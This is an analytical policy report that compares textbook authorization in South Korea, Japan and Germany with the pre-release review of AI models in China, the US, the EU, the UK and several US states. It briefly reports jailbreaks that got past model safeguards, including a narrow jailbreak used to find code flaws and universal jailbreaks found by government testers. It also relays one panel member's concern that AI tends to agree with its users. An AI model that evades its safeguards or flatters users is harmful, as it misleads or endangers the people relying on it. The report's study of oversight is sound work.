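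The ministry had little time to work out such details. It announced the policy in February 2023 and wanted the software in mathematics, English and informatics classes in 2025 and in subjects such as science and social studies by 2028. It invited comments on the draft decree from 29 June to 8 August 2023 and recorded nothing notable in the replies. In its notes to the cabinet, it listed no major issues for discussion and said the changes needed no separate budget.

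윤 and colleagues finished their study that September. They concluded that AI textbooks needed a separate review system from printed books, but they also looked for ways to make the review faster. They proposed that publishers submit reports on their own checks, and suggested a simpler content examination. They also gave their opinion on the ministry's proposal to skip the inspection of sample copies.

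A company's own tests can be good evidence if examiners repeat some of them. Baden-Württemberg accepted publishers' declarations for most subjects, but its institute checked every twelfth volume. The institute had decades of experience reading ordinary books like these, whereas South Korea was considering publishers' reports for a type of product that no examiner had reviewed before.

Nobody yet knew what a proper examination would cost. The foundation had always charged publishers by the page, but the researchers pointed out that this could not work for software that diagnoses and tutors pupils, and they recommended a further study to set the fee. They also needed advice from people who understood the technology. Five of the eight advisers they listed worked for companies, four of them for Elice Group, an education technology firm. The draft decree would have barred from the ministry's textbook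 committee anyone who had worked for a textbook publisher in the previous three years, but that rule did not cover people who helped design the review.

### From approval to lawsuit

Publishers submitted 146 products, and the ministry approved 76 of them in late 2024. The examiners rejected 48% of the products, while Japan rejects about 1% of its books in most years, so they appear to have been much stricter than Japanese examiners. The high rejection rate could also mean that many companies submitted unfinished work to meet the deadline, and it does not show that the approved products were good.

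Pupils began using the software in March 2025. The ministry had planned to make it compulsory, but in January, after a long political dispute, it let schools decide for that year. About a third chose at least one product. Nearly all schools in Daegu did so, compared with fewer than one in ten in Sejong. Schools in both cities could choose from the same approved list, so product quality can hardly explain the difference. The attitude of the local education office probably mattered more.

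Teachers and pupils complained of errors, technical faults and extra work. In August 2025 the National Assembly changed the law to reclassify AI digital textbooks as optional educational materials, and about half of the schools that had been using them stopped. In June 2026 publishers sued for damages, having built products for a market that the ministry had created and the legislature had largely removed.

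### How much was the examiners' fault?

The loss of textbook status does not prove that the review had failed. The National Assembly had already passed a similar law in December 2024, less than a month after the approvals and more than two months before any pupil used the products in class. The acting president vetoed that law in January, and the second law passed in August 2025, after a new president took office in June. Classroom problems may have won the second law some votes, but they cannot explain the first. Many opponents were worried about cost and children's screen time, and examining individual products could not have settled either question.

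The errors are the clearest sign of a weak review, because examiners already knew how to check content. But a complaint from a classroom does not show that an examiner missed an error, since a later update may have introduced it. To find out, the ministry would have to compare the faulty lesson with the version it had approved, which it could do only if it had kept a working copy.

Technical faults are harder to assign. Software that works well in a test room may fail when 30 pupils log in at once over a slow school network. According to MEXT, a member of Japan's panel for Japanese-language textbooks raised the same problem in 2026. The member thought central examiners could hardly test for it because networks differ between municipalities, and suggested letting local authorities try samples before choosing. A trial in ordinary Korean schools would probably have revealed many of these faults,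 but the ministry had not allowed time for one.

Examiners had to judge the content and the technical service. The extra work for teachers, such as the hours needed to learn the system, was mostly outside that task. 윤 and colleagues had noticed the risk. They recommended training adapted to each teacher because earlier research had found that teachers' digital skills varied widely.

The short timetable made all of this worse. Kang Kyung-sook, a member of the National Assembly, said that printed textbooks normally had 18 months for development, nine for review and six for preparation, while the AI textbooks had 12, three and three. The examiners had a third of the usual time to review a more complicated product. They might have missed as many errors with nine months, but nobody can tell from this case, because South Korea introduced a new kind of examination and greatly shortened the review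 time at once.

A better review would probably have produced fewer complaints, but it could not have protected the publishers from the vote in August. Their approvals confirmed that the products met the ministry's criteria. Whether the state also owed the publishers a stable market is a legal question that does not depend on how well the software taught.

### Japan's test for digital content

Until 2026, Japanese law recognized only paper textbooks. Pupils could scan printed codes in them to reach videos and exercises, but this content counted as supplementary material, not as part of the book. Under MEXT's timetable, publishers will write the first textbooks with digital parts in fiscal 2027, the ministry will examine them in fiscal 2028, and elementary schools will start using them in 2030. Japan is thus allowing more than three years between the new law and the first lesson, whereas South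 Korea allowed about two years from the first announcement.

The ministry (MEXT) asked its textbook council in April 2026 how to examine the digital parts of textbooks. A draft it put before the council on 2 September sets two conditions for anything that responds to a pupil. The publisher must be able to explain reliably that the results of a pupil's input are appropriate and accurate, and the examiners must be able to confirm this. A textbook may not include anything that fails either condition.

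A graph that moves when a pupil changes a number would pass review easily. The publisher can provide a formula that covers every possible setting, even if there are millions. An examiner can then enter a few values and check that the line is in the right place. A chatbot has no such formula. Its maker can describe how it trained the model and how often the answers were right in tests, but cannot predict what the chatbot will tell a particular child.

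Testing a chatbot with sample questions gives statistical assurance. If an examiner asks 300 questions, chosen at random from those that pupils are likely to ask, and every answer is correct, the examiner can be 95% confident that the chatbot gets fewer than about 1% of such questions wrong. If pupils ask a million questions a year, that still allows for almost 10,000 wrong answers. A mistake in a printed book is at least the same in every copy, so one teacher who notices it can have it corrected for everyone.

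The council's other proposals would keep the digital parts similar to a printed book. Each screenful would have a page number so that a teacher could tell the class where to look. Everything in the curriculum would have to appear in words and still pictures, except for material such as recordings for foreign-language listening practice. A pupil whose tablet failed could therefore still learn almost everything from the rest of the book. Unlike South Korea, which had tried to build an examination to suit the software, the Japanese council is limiting the software to what its existing examination can handle.

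The council published a first summary of its conclusions on 13 October. *教科書の動画は1本3分まで、1点あたり20〜90分 検定調査審議会が第一次論点整理* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the council kept the test and most of the draft's other proposals and added more exact limits. Each video could last up to about three minutes, and the videos for each book could total 20 to 90 minutes, depending on the subject. The council had found one textbook whose codes led to more than five hours of video.

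A separate committee is deciding how much of a textbook may be digital. Its October draft barred fully digital textbooks in the first four grades and allowed them from the fifth grade only in foreign languages and some practical subjects, according to 日本時事新聞's *「全てデジタル」の教科書、小4以下は認めず 文科省会議の素案、11月30日に案を審議* (2026). The committee was scheduled to discuss a revised version on 30 November.

### What the examiners would still not see

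Even under these limits, the examiners would take some things on trust. Publishers would have to submit digital content in common file formats, but if a simulation did not fit into one, MEXT's draft would let them send a detailed description in words, pictures or video instead. The examiners would then be judging the publisher's own account of the simulation, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that they must be able to confirm the results.

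Functions that leave the content unchanged, such as reading a passage aloud or enlarging the letters, would get an even lighter check. The publisher would list each function and its purpose, and the ministry would not test whether it worked. The council wants to publish these lists after the review so schools can use them when choosing a book. It recognized that a harmless-looking function can defeat the purpose of a lesson, such as a button in an English textbook that translates the text into Japanese.

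In the comments that MEXT collected, a member of the science panel asked whether examiners should at least try out the simulations. A pupil might choose unsafe conditions in a chemistry exercise and see a misleading result. This is a good objection, because a description is likely to cover the settings the publisher had in mind, but the dangerous settings may be ones the publisher never considered.

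Some members of the foreign-language panel said their workload was already heavy, and one warned that examiners could not keep giving reliable opinions if the material kept growing. In response, the council proposes to appoint extra specialists for digital content. It would keep the present fee, ¥440 a page for a junior high school book, and add a charge that rises with the number of digital items. The page fee for a 250-page book comes to ¥110,000, which would not pay for many hours of testing. One panel suggested a trial run before the first real examination, since unexpected problems were likely.

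### Links and updates

The council would ban links to outside websites. A publisher cannot correct a page that belongs to someone else, and the owner may change or delete it without notice, so pupils could later find something quite different from what examiners approved. Several panel members supported the ban, partly because teachers already had more codes than they could use. Others thought it went too far. One member of the social studies panel noted that it would exclude even government websites and leave textbooks with less freedom than they have now.

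Publishers would have to submit files for examination rather than give examiners access to a server. The council's reason, according to 春夏冬, is that the product must stay the same until the examination ends. Examiners of printed books never had this problem, because printed copies do not change.

Once a book is in schools, the publisher could correct misprints and false statements in the digital part as soon as the minister agreed. New statistics and other optional changes would have to wait for the school holidays. A teacher who prepares a lesson around one graph should not find a different one the next morning. The publisher would also have to tell pupils what it had changed and when.

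In fiscal 2025 publishers asked to correct or update about 40,000 passages in authorized textbooks, and the council complained that many were misprints they should have found earlier. With digital books, pupils in the same class could have different versions if some tablets failed to update. Panel members therefore asked for a record of changes and access to earlier versions. One member suggested that schools might consider the number of corrections when choosing a book. That could reward careful publishers, but it could also discourage them from reporting mistakes.

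South Korea's draft relied more on punishment, letting the ministry withdraw approval if it found that a service had changed. Japan's proposals would control the changes themselves, which is safer if its ministry can keep up with the requests. Handling 40,000 passages a year is already a lot of work, and an AI product can change in ways that no list of altered passages would show.

### Why Japan left AI undecided

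The October summary did not settle whether a textbook may contain AI. The council was thinking of AI that generates answers or suggestions, assesses pupils, or recognizes speech and images, so the question covers the diagnostic functions of the Korean products as well as chatbots. It listed five matters to settle first:

- whether a textbook needs AI, given what supplementary materials can do
- which kinds of AI could be suitable
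- how to ensure that the AI performs reliably and that its output is appropriate and accurate
- how AI fits with the purpose of textbook authorization
- what criteria, methods and staff the examination would need

In the comments that MEXT published, most of the experts who mentioned AI opposed including it for now. A foreign-language specialist said that authorization could hardly guarantee an AI's answers because they are not fixed. An informatics specialist considered it unrealistic to authorize generative AI at all, since companies update it every three to six months. At that rate, a product submitted in spring 2028 and used until spring 2034 would go through 12 to 24 updates. The informatics specialist also thought that restricting the AI's answers to what the authorization criteria allow would make it much less useful.

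These are two separate difficulties. A company could deal with the updates by agreeing to freeze its model for six years, but pupils would have a very old model by the end, and the examiners would still not know how it answers questions they had not asked. Making the model give the same answer every time would not help much either, because it could give the same wrong answer every time.

A member of the science panel disagreed with the cautious majority. If AI had to wait for the curriculum after next, it would not reach pupils' textbooks until the 2040s, which the member thought was too slow for such a fast-changing technology. The member also thought schools needed AI that gives hints and encourages children to think further, rather than giving them the answer. Another panel member worried that AI tends to agree with its users, and preferred simulations in which pupils change the conditions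 and see what happens.

Postponing the council's decision carries a risk. Several of the experts who wanted AI kept out of textbooks were happy for schools to use it as supplementary material, for example to practise English conversation or pronunciation. A member of the moral education panel pointed out that schools like books with convenient digital extras. If the ministry restricts the textbook itself, publishers may compete instead on these extras, which do not go through authorization.

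South Korea's AI products ended up in much the same position when they lost their textbook status. In both countries, a pupil can now study from a book whose captions an examiner has checked one by one, then ask about it using a chatbot that no textbook examiner has tested.

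## How are AI models reviewed before release today?

Government specialists may have tested the model behind a pupil's chatbot before its release, but they would have checked for dangers or forbidden political content, not how well it teaches. Of the governments compared here, only China's requires companies to complete a review before opening a chatbot to the public. The US federal review is formally voluntary. The European Union requires documents and can intervene later, and the United Kingdom tests models but cannot block them.

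### China's question banks

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Research models and tools that a company uses only internally are exempt.

The company, or an assessor it hires, first checks for compliance with the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values" and include incitement to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others include stealing trade secrets, invading privacy and giving unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company has to check its training data as well as the model's answers.

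| What the company checks | Minimum amount | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

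The last check makes the others harder to game. A company could make its model look safe by having it refuse every question about politics or ethnic groups, but the model would then fail on the ordinary questions about Chinese history and culture that it should answer.

Under the Chinese standard, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. Japan's textbook council, by contrast, wants a publisher to explain why every response will be accurate. A sample of 1,000 is large enough to measure the failure rate well. If a model would answer 12% of the question bank unacceptably, it has about a 3% chance of passing on 1,000 questions drawn at random. But the company builds the bank, so a poor model can score well if the questions are easy.

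The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that Chinese officials also put their own questions to the models, so the regulator does not rely on the company's figures alone. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company guessed what to change and passed on its second attempt, and the whole process took months. Florida's textbook publishers had a similar experience with undefined prohibitions, although the Chinese standard does name the risks.

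By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the procedure. China calls it a filing, not a licence, but a company must complete it before opening its service to the public.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The main American examiner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. It tests models under agreements with their developers. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones.

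NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI, a centre within NIST, has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements also cover testing after release, so the number of pre-deployment reviews may be lower. Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because when a model refuses to explain a cyberattack, examiners cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. Specialists from other parts of government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

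The announcement does not give the criteria for a good or bad result, and CAISI has no power to refuse a model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a CAISI director who was hired in April and fired within days, and a successor who resigned after a few months. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

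The centre has also stopped publishing its findings. Senator Budd raised reports in a letter that somebody had directed it to stop (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could now soften the findings. Others think the centre may gain influence and money from being closer to the president. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which is happening while the results stay secret.

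### The order of 2 June

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the country's electronic intelligence service) and the civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting other officials.

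The order's text uses only cyber ability to decide which models are covered. It might not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at biology, though CAISI could still test that model under its agreement with the developer.

A developer may ask the government whether a model is covered by the order, and may then give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are selected organizations that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Public release may come later, although many accounts describe the 30 days as the period just before it. The order sets no deadline for a decision because, formally, there is no decision to make. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it creates no rights that a developer could enforce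 in court.

The agencies put the details in a separate framework, which the White House has not published. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the National Cyber Director's office had shown a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly sent back edits. The largest developers therefore helped write the rules for their own review. In Texas, by contrast, anyone can comment on a draft scoring guide for textbooks, not only publishers.

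Most of what outsiders know about the final version comes from people whom officials briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, if the models have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition, and it excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, officials are to keep a model in a high-security environment and limit and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. This avoids the problem Texas created when its board voted on sample books and publishers' promises.

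The classified threshold also limits what companies can know. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the government will share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate". Secrecy is reasonable here, since publishing a hacking test would let developers train for it and could help attackers. The case for secrecy is weaker for the rest of the framework, such as its confidentiality rules and the way officials choose partners.

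Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the documents on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The government agreed in September to look for key documents but then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

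The refusal was informative because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list, which includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government also said the names came from companies' confidential customer lists, which suggests developers propose partners and officials choose among them.

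### Two models withdrawn, one delayed

Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could instead stop a model with export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

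Anthropic had already released both models, so this was a recall. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. The technique was to ask Fable to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor, previously known flaws, and wrote that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

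The company distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before its launch without finding one. Anthropic argued that no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so withdrawing models for having one would halt almost all new releases. This is a strong argument if the demonstration was the government's only evidence. But Anthropic had a lot to lose from the ban, and officials may have had evidence they did not share.

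Although the US government had helped test the models before launch, this cooperation gave Anthropic no assurance that it could keep selling them. A Japanese publisher whose textbook passes authorization, by contrast, can at least sell it for the rest of the cycle.

The controls lasted 18 days. The department first let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 in part, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. That wording does not identify a fault or a correction, whereas a textbook publisher in Japan would have received a numbered list.

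On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it had identified to the government, and said officials had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration agreed to a broad launch about 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

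### Licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its best models. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion by 26 June. Conner (2026) also calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, but he wrote the Center for American Progress article too, so the two count as one opinion. He lists questions that outsiders cannot answer, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

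The case against this label is that the order expressly rules out licensing, OpenAI agreed to the request, and export controls would exist without the framework. Some of the critics accept that a government may need to stop a dangerous model. Conner, for example, proposes letting the president restrict one temporarily, with required disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision.

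A clearer test of whether review is voluntary would be a developer that refused to submit a covered model and released it anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI both worked with the government before launch, so neither provides that test. But a company considering refusal would have to weigh what happened to Anthropic, because the order does not protect it from the same treatment. For the largest developers, review is probably voluntary only in that no written rule sets a penalty for refusing.

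In some ways the arrangement is harsher than an ordinary licence, because a licensing authority normally publishes its conditions, gives reasons when it refuses and lets the applicant appeal. Secret criteria also make political capture hard to detect. Conner points out that officials could give early access to one political party and not the other without anybody finding out, though he offers no evidence that they have.

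### Documents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A developer does not need permission to release a model, but it must keep technical documents on the model's design, size, training method and training data, and on its use of computing power and energy. The Commission's AI Office can ask for these documents at any time. The developer must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

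Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The law presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft, report serious incidents, and document its tests and their results.

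Most of the large developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they send the AI Office a safety report on each such model by the time they put it on the market. The office may therefore receive the report on the day of release, too late to examine the model before then.

The Commission's main powers therefore apply after release. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. This resembles Rhineland-Palatinate's simplified procedure for textbooks, but the penalties are much larger.

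### Tests without a veto in the United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money than its American counterpart but even less power behind it. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, whether they can act without supervision, and how well their safeguards hold. It was one of the bodies that attacked Fable's safeguards before launch. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot block a model's release, attach conditions or fine anyone.

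The UK AI Security Institute can publish its findings, and does so more freely than CAISI now does. In November 2024 the two institutes released a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. The American testers had routinely got past the safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks. Anthropic had released the model the month before, so buyers could already use it when they learned of the weakness.

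The British institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that they were getting harder to find. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the institute published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models.

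Findings like these can persuade a developer to fix a problem, and customers and legislators can act on them too. EdReports has a similar role in American schools.

### American states check developers' own promises

California, New York and Illinois do not examine models before release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

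New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report incidents. From 2028, Illinois will also require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

Under all three laws, the developer writes most of the standard that applies to it. California can penalize a company for breaking its published framework, but the state does not approve the framework first. An auditor who checked only whether a company followed its own rules could pass one whose rules were weak. The laws may also be short-lived. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

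The table compares the position in December 2026.

| Regime | Who examines | Criteria | Who decides on release | Timing | Consequence of refusal or a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Company or its assessor, then the internet regulator | 31 listed risks, with numerical pass marks | Internet regulator | Months in one reported case | No public launch |
| US federal | CAISI and other agencies | Classified cyber test; other criteria unpublished | Developer on paper, though officials asked OpenAI to limit a launch | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | No stated penalty; export controls used once, after release |
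| European Union | Developer; the Commission can test later | Duties in the AI Act, stricter for systemic risk | Developer | Safety report due by release under the voluntary code | Restriction, recall, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | The institute's own tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards | Developer | No fixed period | None in law; possible bad publicity |
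| California, New York, Illinois | Developer; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Mostly the developer's own published framework | Developer | Incident reports within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Fines for breaking the law, but no power to refuse a release |

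## Which features of textbook review would work for AI?

A government can copy one feature of textbook review without the others, and several are useful even where no one has the power to reject a product. Most address a particular failure, such as rejecting a book without giving reasons or using an examiner who has ties to the publisher. Whether a feature suits AI depends on whether AI review can fail in the same way and how much the feature would cost.

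### Does a review need the power to refuse?

Under approval regulation, a company must test its product and may sell it only once a public authority has accepted the results. The best-known example is the approval of medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) thought that simply copying this system would work badly for frontier models. The product to be approved is hard to define, nobody can reliably predict the harms, and several companies may share responsibility for what one model does. Carpenter and Ezell hoped that better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation would reduce these difficulties.

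*Certified Safe* (2024) was more favourable. It urged governments to consider approval seriously, but also listed groundwork they should do before applying it to frontier models. It noted that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Like a textbook, such a device has a stated purpose, so examiners know what to test it for.

This work came two years before the US government, which had no approval system, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A country that never adopts an approval system may still stop a model, so it needs rules for how officials do that.

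### Examiners who do not decide

An authority that wants a particular result can shape the evidence for it. The Texas agency could have done this when it organized the review of its own Bluebonnet lessons. Some German states had separate bodies examine and approve textbooks. Until 2008–09, for example, a state institute in Schleswig-Holstein examined the books and the ministry approved them, according to Stöber.

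A decision-maker can still ignore reviewers who are separate from it. The Texas board rejected Chiras's environmental science book although agency staff, the education commissioner and university reviewers had all supported its approval. But because people outside the board had examined the book, outsiders could see that the board had gone against the reviewers' findings.

The United States does little to separate reviewing AI models from making decisions about them. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also imposed the export controls on Anthropic. The European Commission can both test a model and fine its developer, though it may appoint outside experts to do the testing. Britain's institute reviews models but has no decisions to make about them, and that is the only reason the two are separate there.

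The Texas board's supporters objected on democratic grounds to separating the examiners from the board. They told the House Research Organization that the commissioner, who answered to the governor, weakened an elected board by having too much influence over the choice of examiners. Independent AI examiners would also be unelected, and they could limit ministers' options through their choice of tests. Ministers could keep control of the criteria and the final decision, provided the examiners' findings reach the public or at least a legislative committee. Separating the jobs achieves very little if ministers can also edit the findings.

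### A closed list of grounds

A closed list names every ground on which an authority may refuse a product. The idea is old in Germany, where in 1813–14 the Prussian education reformer Süvern opposed making schools use uniform books and would at most have let the state exclude bad ones. A closed list protects publishers from prohibitions like Florida's, which they could not interpret, but only if its terms are narrow. Texas had a closed list in 2001, but its board stretched "factual error" to cover omissions.

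China's list of 31 risks is the closest thing to a closed list of grounds for AI, but an employee of one company still could not tell why its model had failed. The US government has not published a list of grounds, and its test of hacking ability is classified.

An authority has a better reason to resist a closed list for AI than for textbooks. Examiners might discover a dangerous ability missing from the list, and it would be foolish to release the model anyway. A law could include an emergency ground limited to risks of serious physical harm or major damage to infrastructure. The authority could then delay a model for, say, 30 days, after which it would have to add the danger to the list or allow the release. These limits matter because supporters of the Texas board once argued that the prospect of "unsuitable books" was an extraordinary circumstance.

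### Reasons and a right of reply

Written reasons would have helped in the Chiras case, where the board never said which ground it was using. Bavarian examiners have to list each defect precisely and justify it, so a publisher can see what led to their judgement, even if it is wrong. Anthropic got much less explanation in June 2026, since by its account the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

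A right of reply is more useful when the reply goes to someone who did not make the original decision. In Baden-Württemberg, the institute that refused a book also decided the publisher's objection. It may have corrected obvious mistakes, but it had little reason to reconsider a judgement it had just made. In the EU, a developer can challenge a fine in court, where it gets an independent but probably slow hearing.

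Publishing the full reasons for a decision can be dangerous in AI review, because a report that explains exactly how examiners got past a model's safeguards also shows attackers how to do it. That justifies keeping the details from the public, but not from the developer, which needs them to fix the fault. If the developer and the authority disagree, a judge or technical expert with security clearance could check the evidence. In an emergency, the authority could stop the model first and hear the developer within days. Anthropic's models were restricted for 18 days, which was long enough for a short hearing.

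### Who should choose and pay the examiner?

In Bavaria, publishers pay the examiners but the ministry chooses them, so taxpayers don't bear the whole cost and a publisher can't look for a lenient examiner. Japanese publishers who paid teachers for opinions chose the teachers themselves, which is why the payments looked like bribes.

The arrangement at OpenAI is almost the reverse of Bavaria's. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, agreed in November 2026 to assess some of the company's internal tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it accepts no fee, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those checks are sensible, but a government could do them without giving the company a veto over its examiners. Working without a fee removes one source of pressure, but donors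 or other clients then have to pay for the work.

A government fee would give public examiners steadier funding. CAISI's budget does not rise when developers submit more models. But the Bavarian system relies on officials to choose the examiners, and they may lack the knowledge to choose well or may prefer people who share their politics. Officials could publish the qualifications examiners need, keep a pool of people who meet them, and assign examiners from it by lot. For frontier models, the pool might be very small.

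### What a second examination adds

Bavaria uses a second examiner to catch what the first one misses. In 2010 other states used one or three, but the number of examiners is a poor measure of how thorough they were. Brandenburg's three examiners usually wrote three to five pages each, at most 15 in total, while Bavaria's two wrote at least 20 between them.

Four organizations are to assess OpenAI's work from inside the company, and they are looking at mostly different questions, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Some of the work concerns preventing bad behaviour and some concerns catching it. Dividing the work this way covers more ground than four reviews of the same questions would, but if only one group examines a safeguard, nobody can use the overlap between two sets of findings to estimate how many weaknesses both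 missed.

Duplicating tests uses up scarce specialists and gives more people access to a secret model, so an authority could duplicate only the tests where a missed danger would do the most harm. For instance, two teams could attack the same biological safeguards for the same number of hours without sharing notes. The teams should also have different training.

### Fuller scrutiny for riskier products

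A board that spreads its examiners evenly over hundreds of products may check all of them badly. Several German states reserve the full examination for history, politics, ethics and similar subjects. AI laws also sort products. The EU's stricter duties start at a certain amount of computing power, the American order sorts by hacking ability, and California's criteria also include revenue.

A revenue limit can exempt a small company with a dangerous model, and a developer may be able to stay under a computing-power limit by reaching the same ability with less computing. An authority could instead run a short set of tests for dangerous abilities on every new model near the frontier, then fully examine those that score high. This would cost more than checking a reported figure, but it would sort models by a much closer measure of the danger.

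The remaining products could go through a simplified procedure with spot checks, which works only if the checks make lying unprofitable.

### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose a false declaration gains a firm an amount *g*, and the authority has a chance *q* of detecting it. If it does, the firm loses the gain and also pays a penalty *F*. On average, a false declaration is then worth

(1 − q) × g − q × F

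This is negative, so cheating stops paying, when

F > g × (1 − q) / q

Baden-Württemberg's institute checked every twelfth volume. If a check always exposes a false declaration, the chance of detection, q, is 1/12, and the penalty must exceed (11/12) ÷ (1/12) = 11 times the firm's gain, g. If a check catches only half of the false declarations, q falls to 1/24 and the penalty must exceed 23g. If the firm can keep its gain even after detection, these thresholds rise to 12g and 24g. The institute's actual sanction, a correction at the next reprint, was far smaller.

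| Declarations checked | False declarations a check catches | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | All | 1/12 | 11g |
| 1 in 12 | Half | 1/24 | 23g |
| 1 in 4 | Half | 1/8 | 7g |
| All | Half | 1/2 | g |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its frontier AI law, and New York's fines will reach the same amount for a first violation. If one case in twelve is checked, the risk of a $1 million fine outweighs a gain from a violation of up to about $91,000, or $43,000 if half of the checks miss the violation. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, about the smallest that these laws cover, takes in $91,000 in about an hour and a half.

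The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, is much stronger. Divided by 11, it is 0.27% of turnover, or about one day's sales. Divided by 23, it is about 11 hours' sales. A false safety report that let a company release its model a month before a rival could easily be worth more than that.

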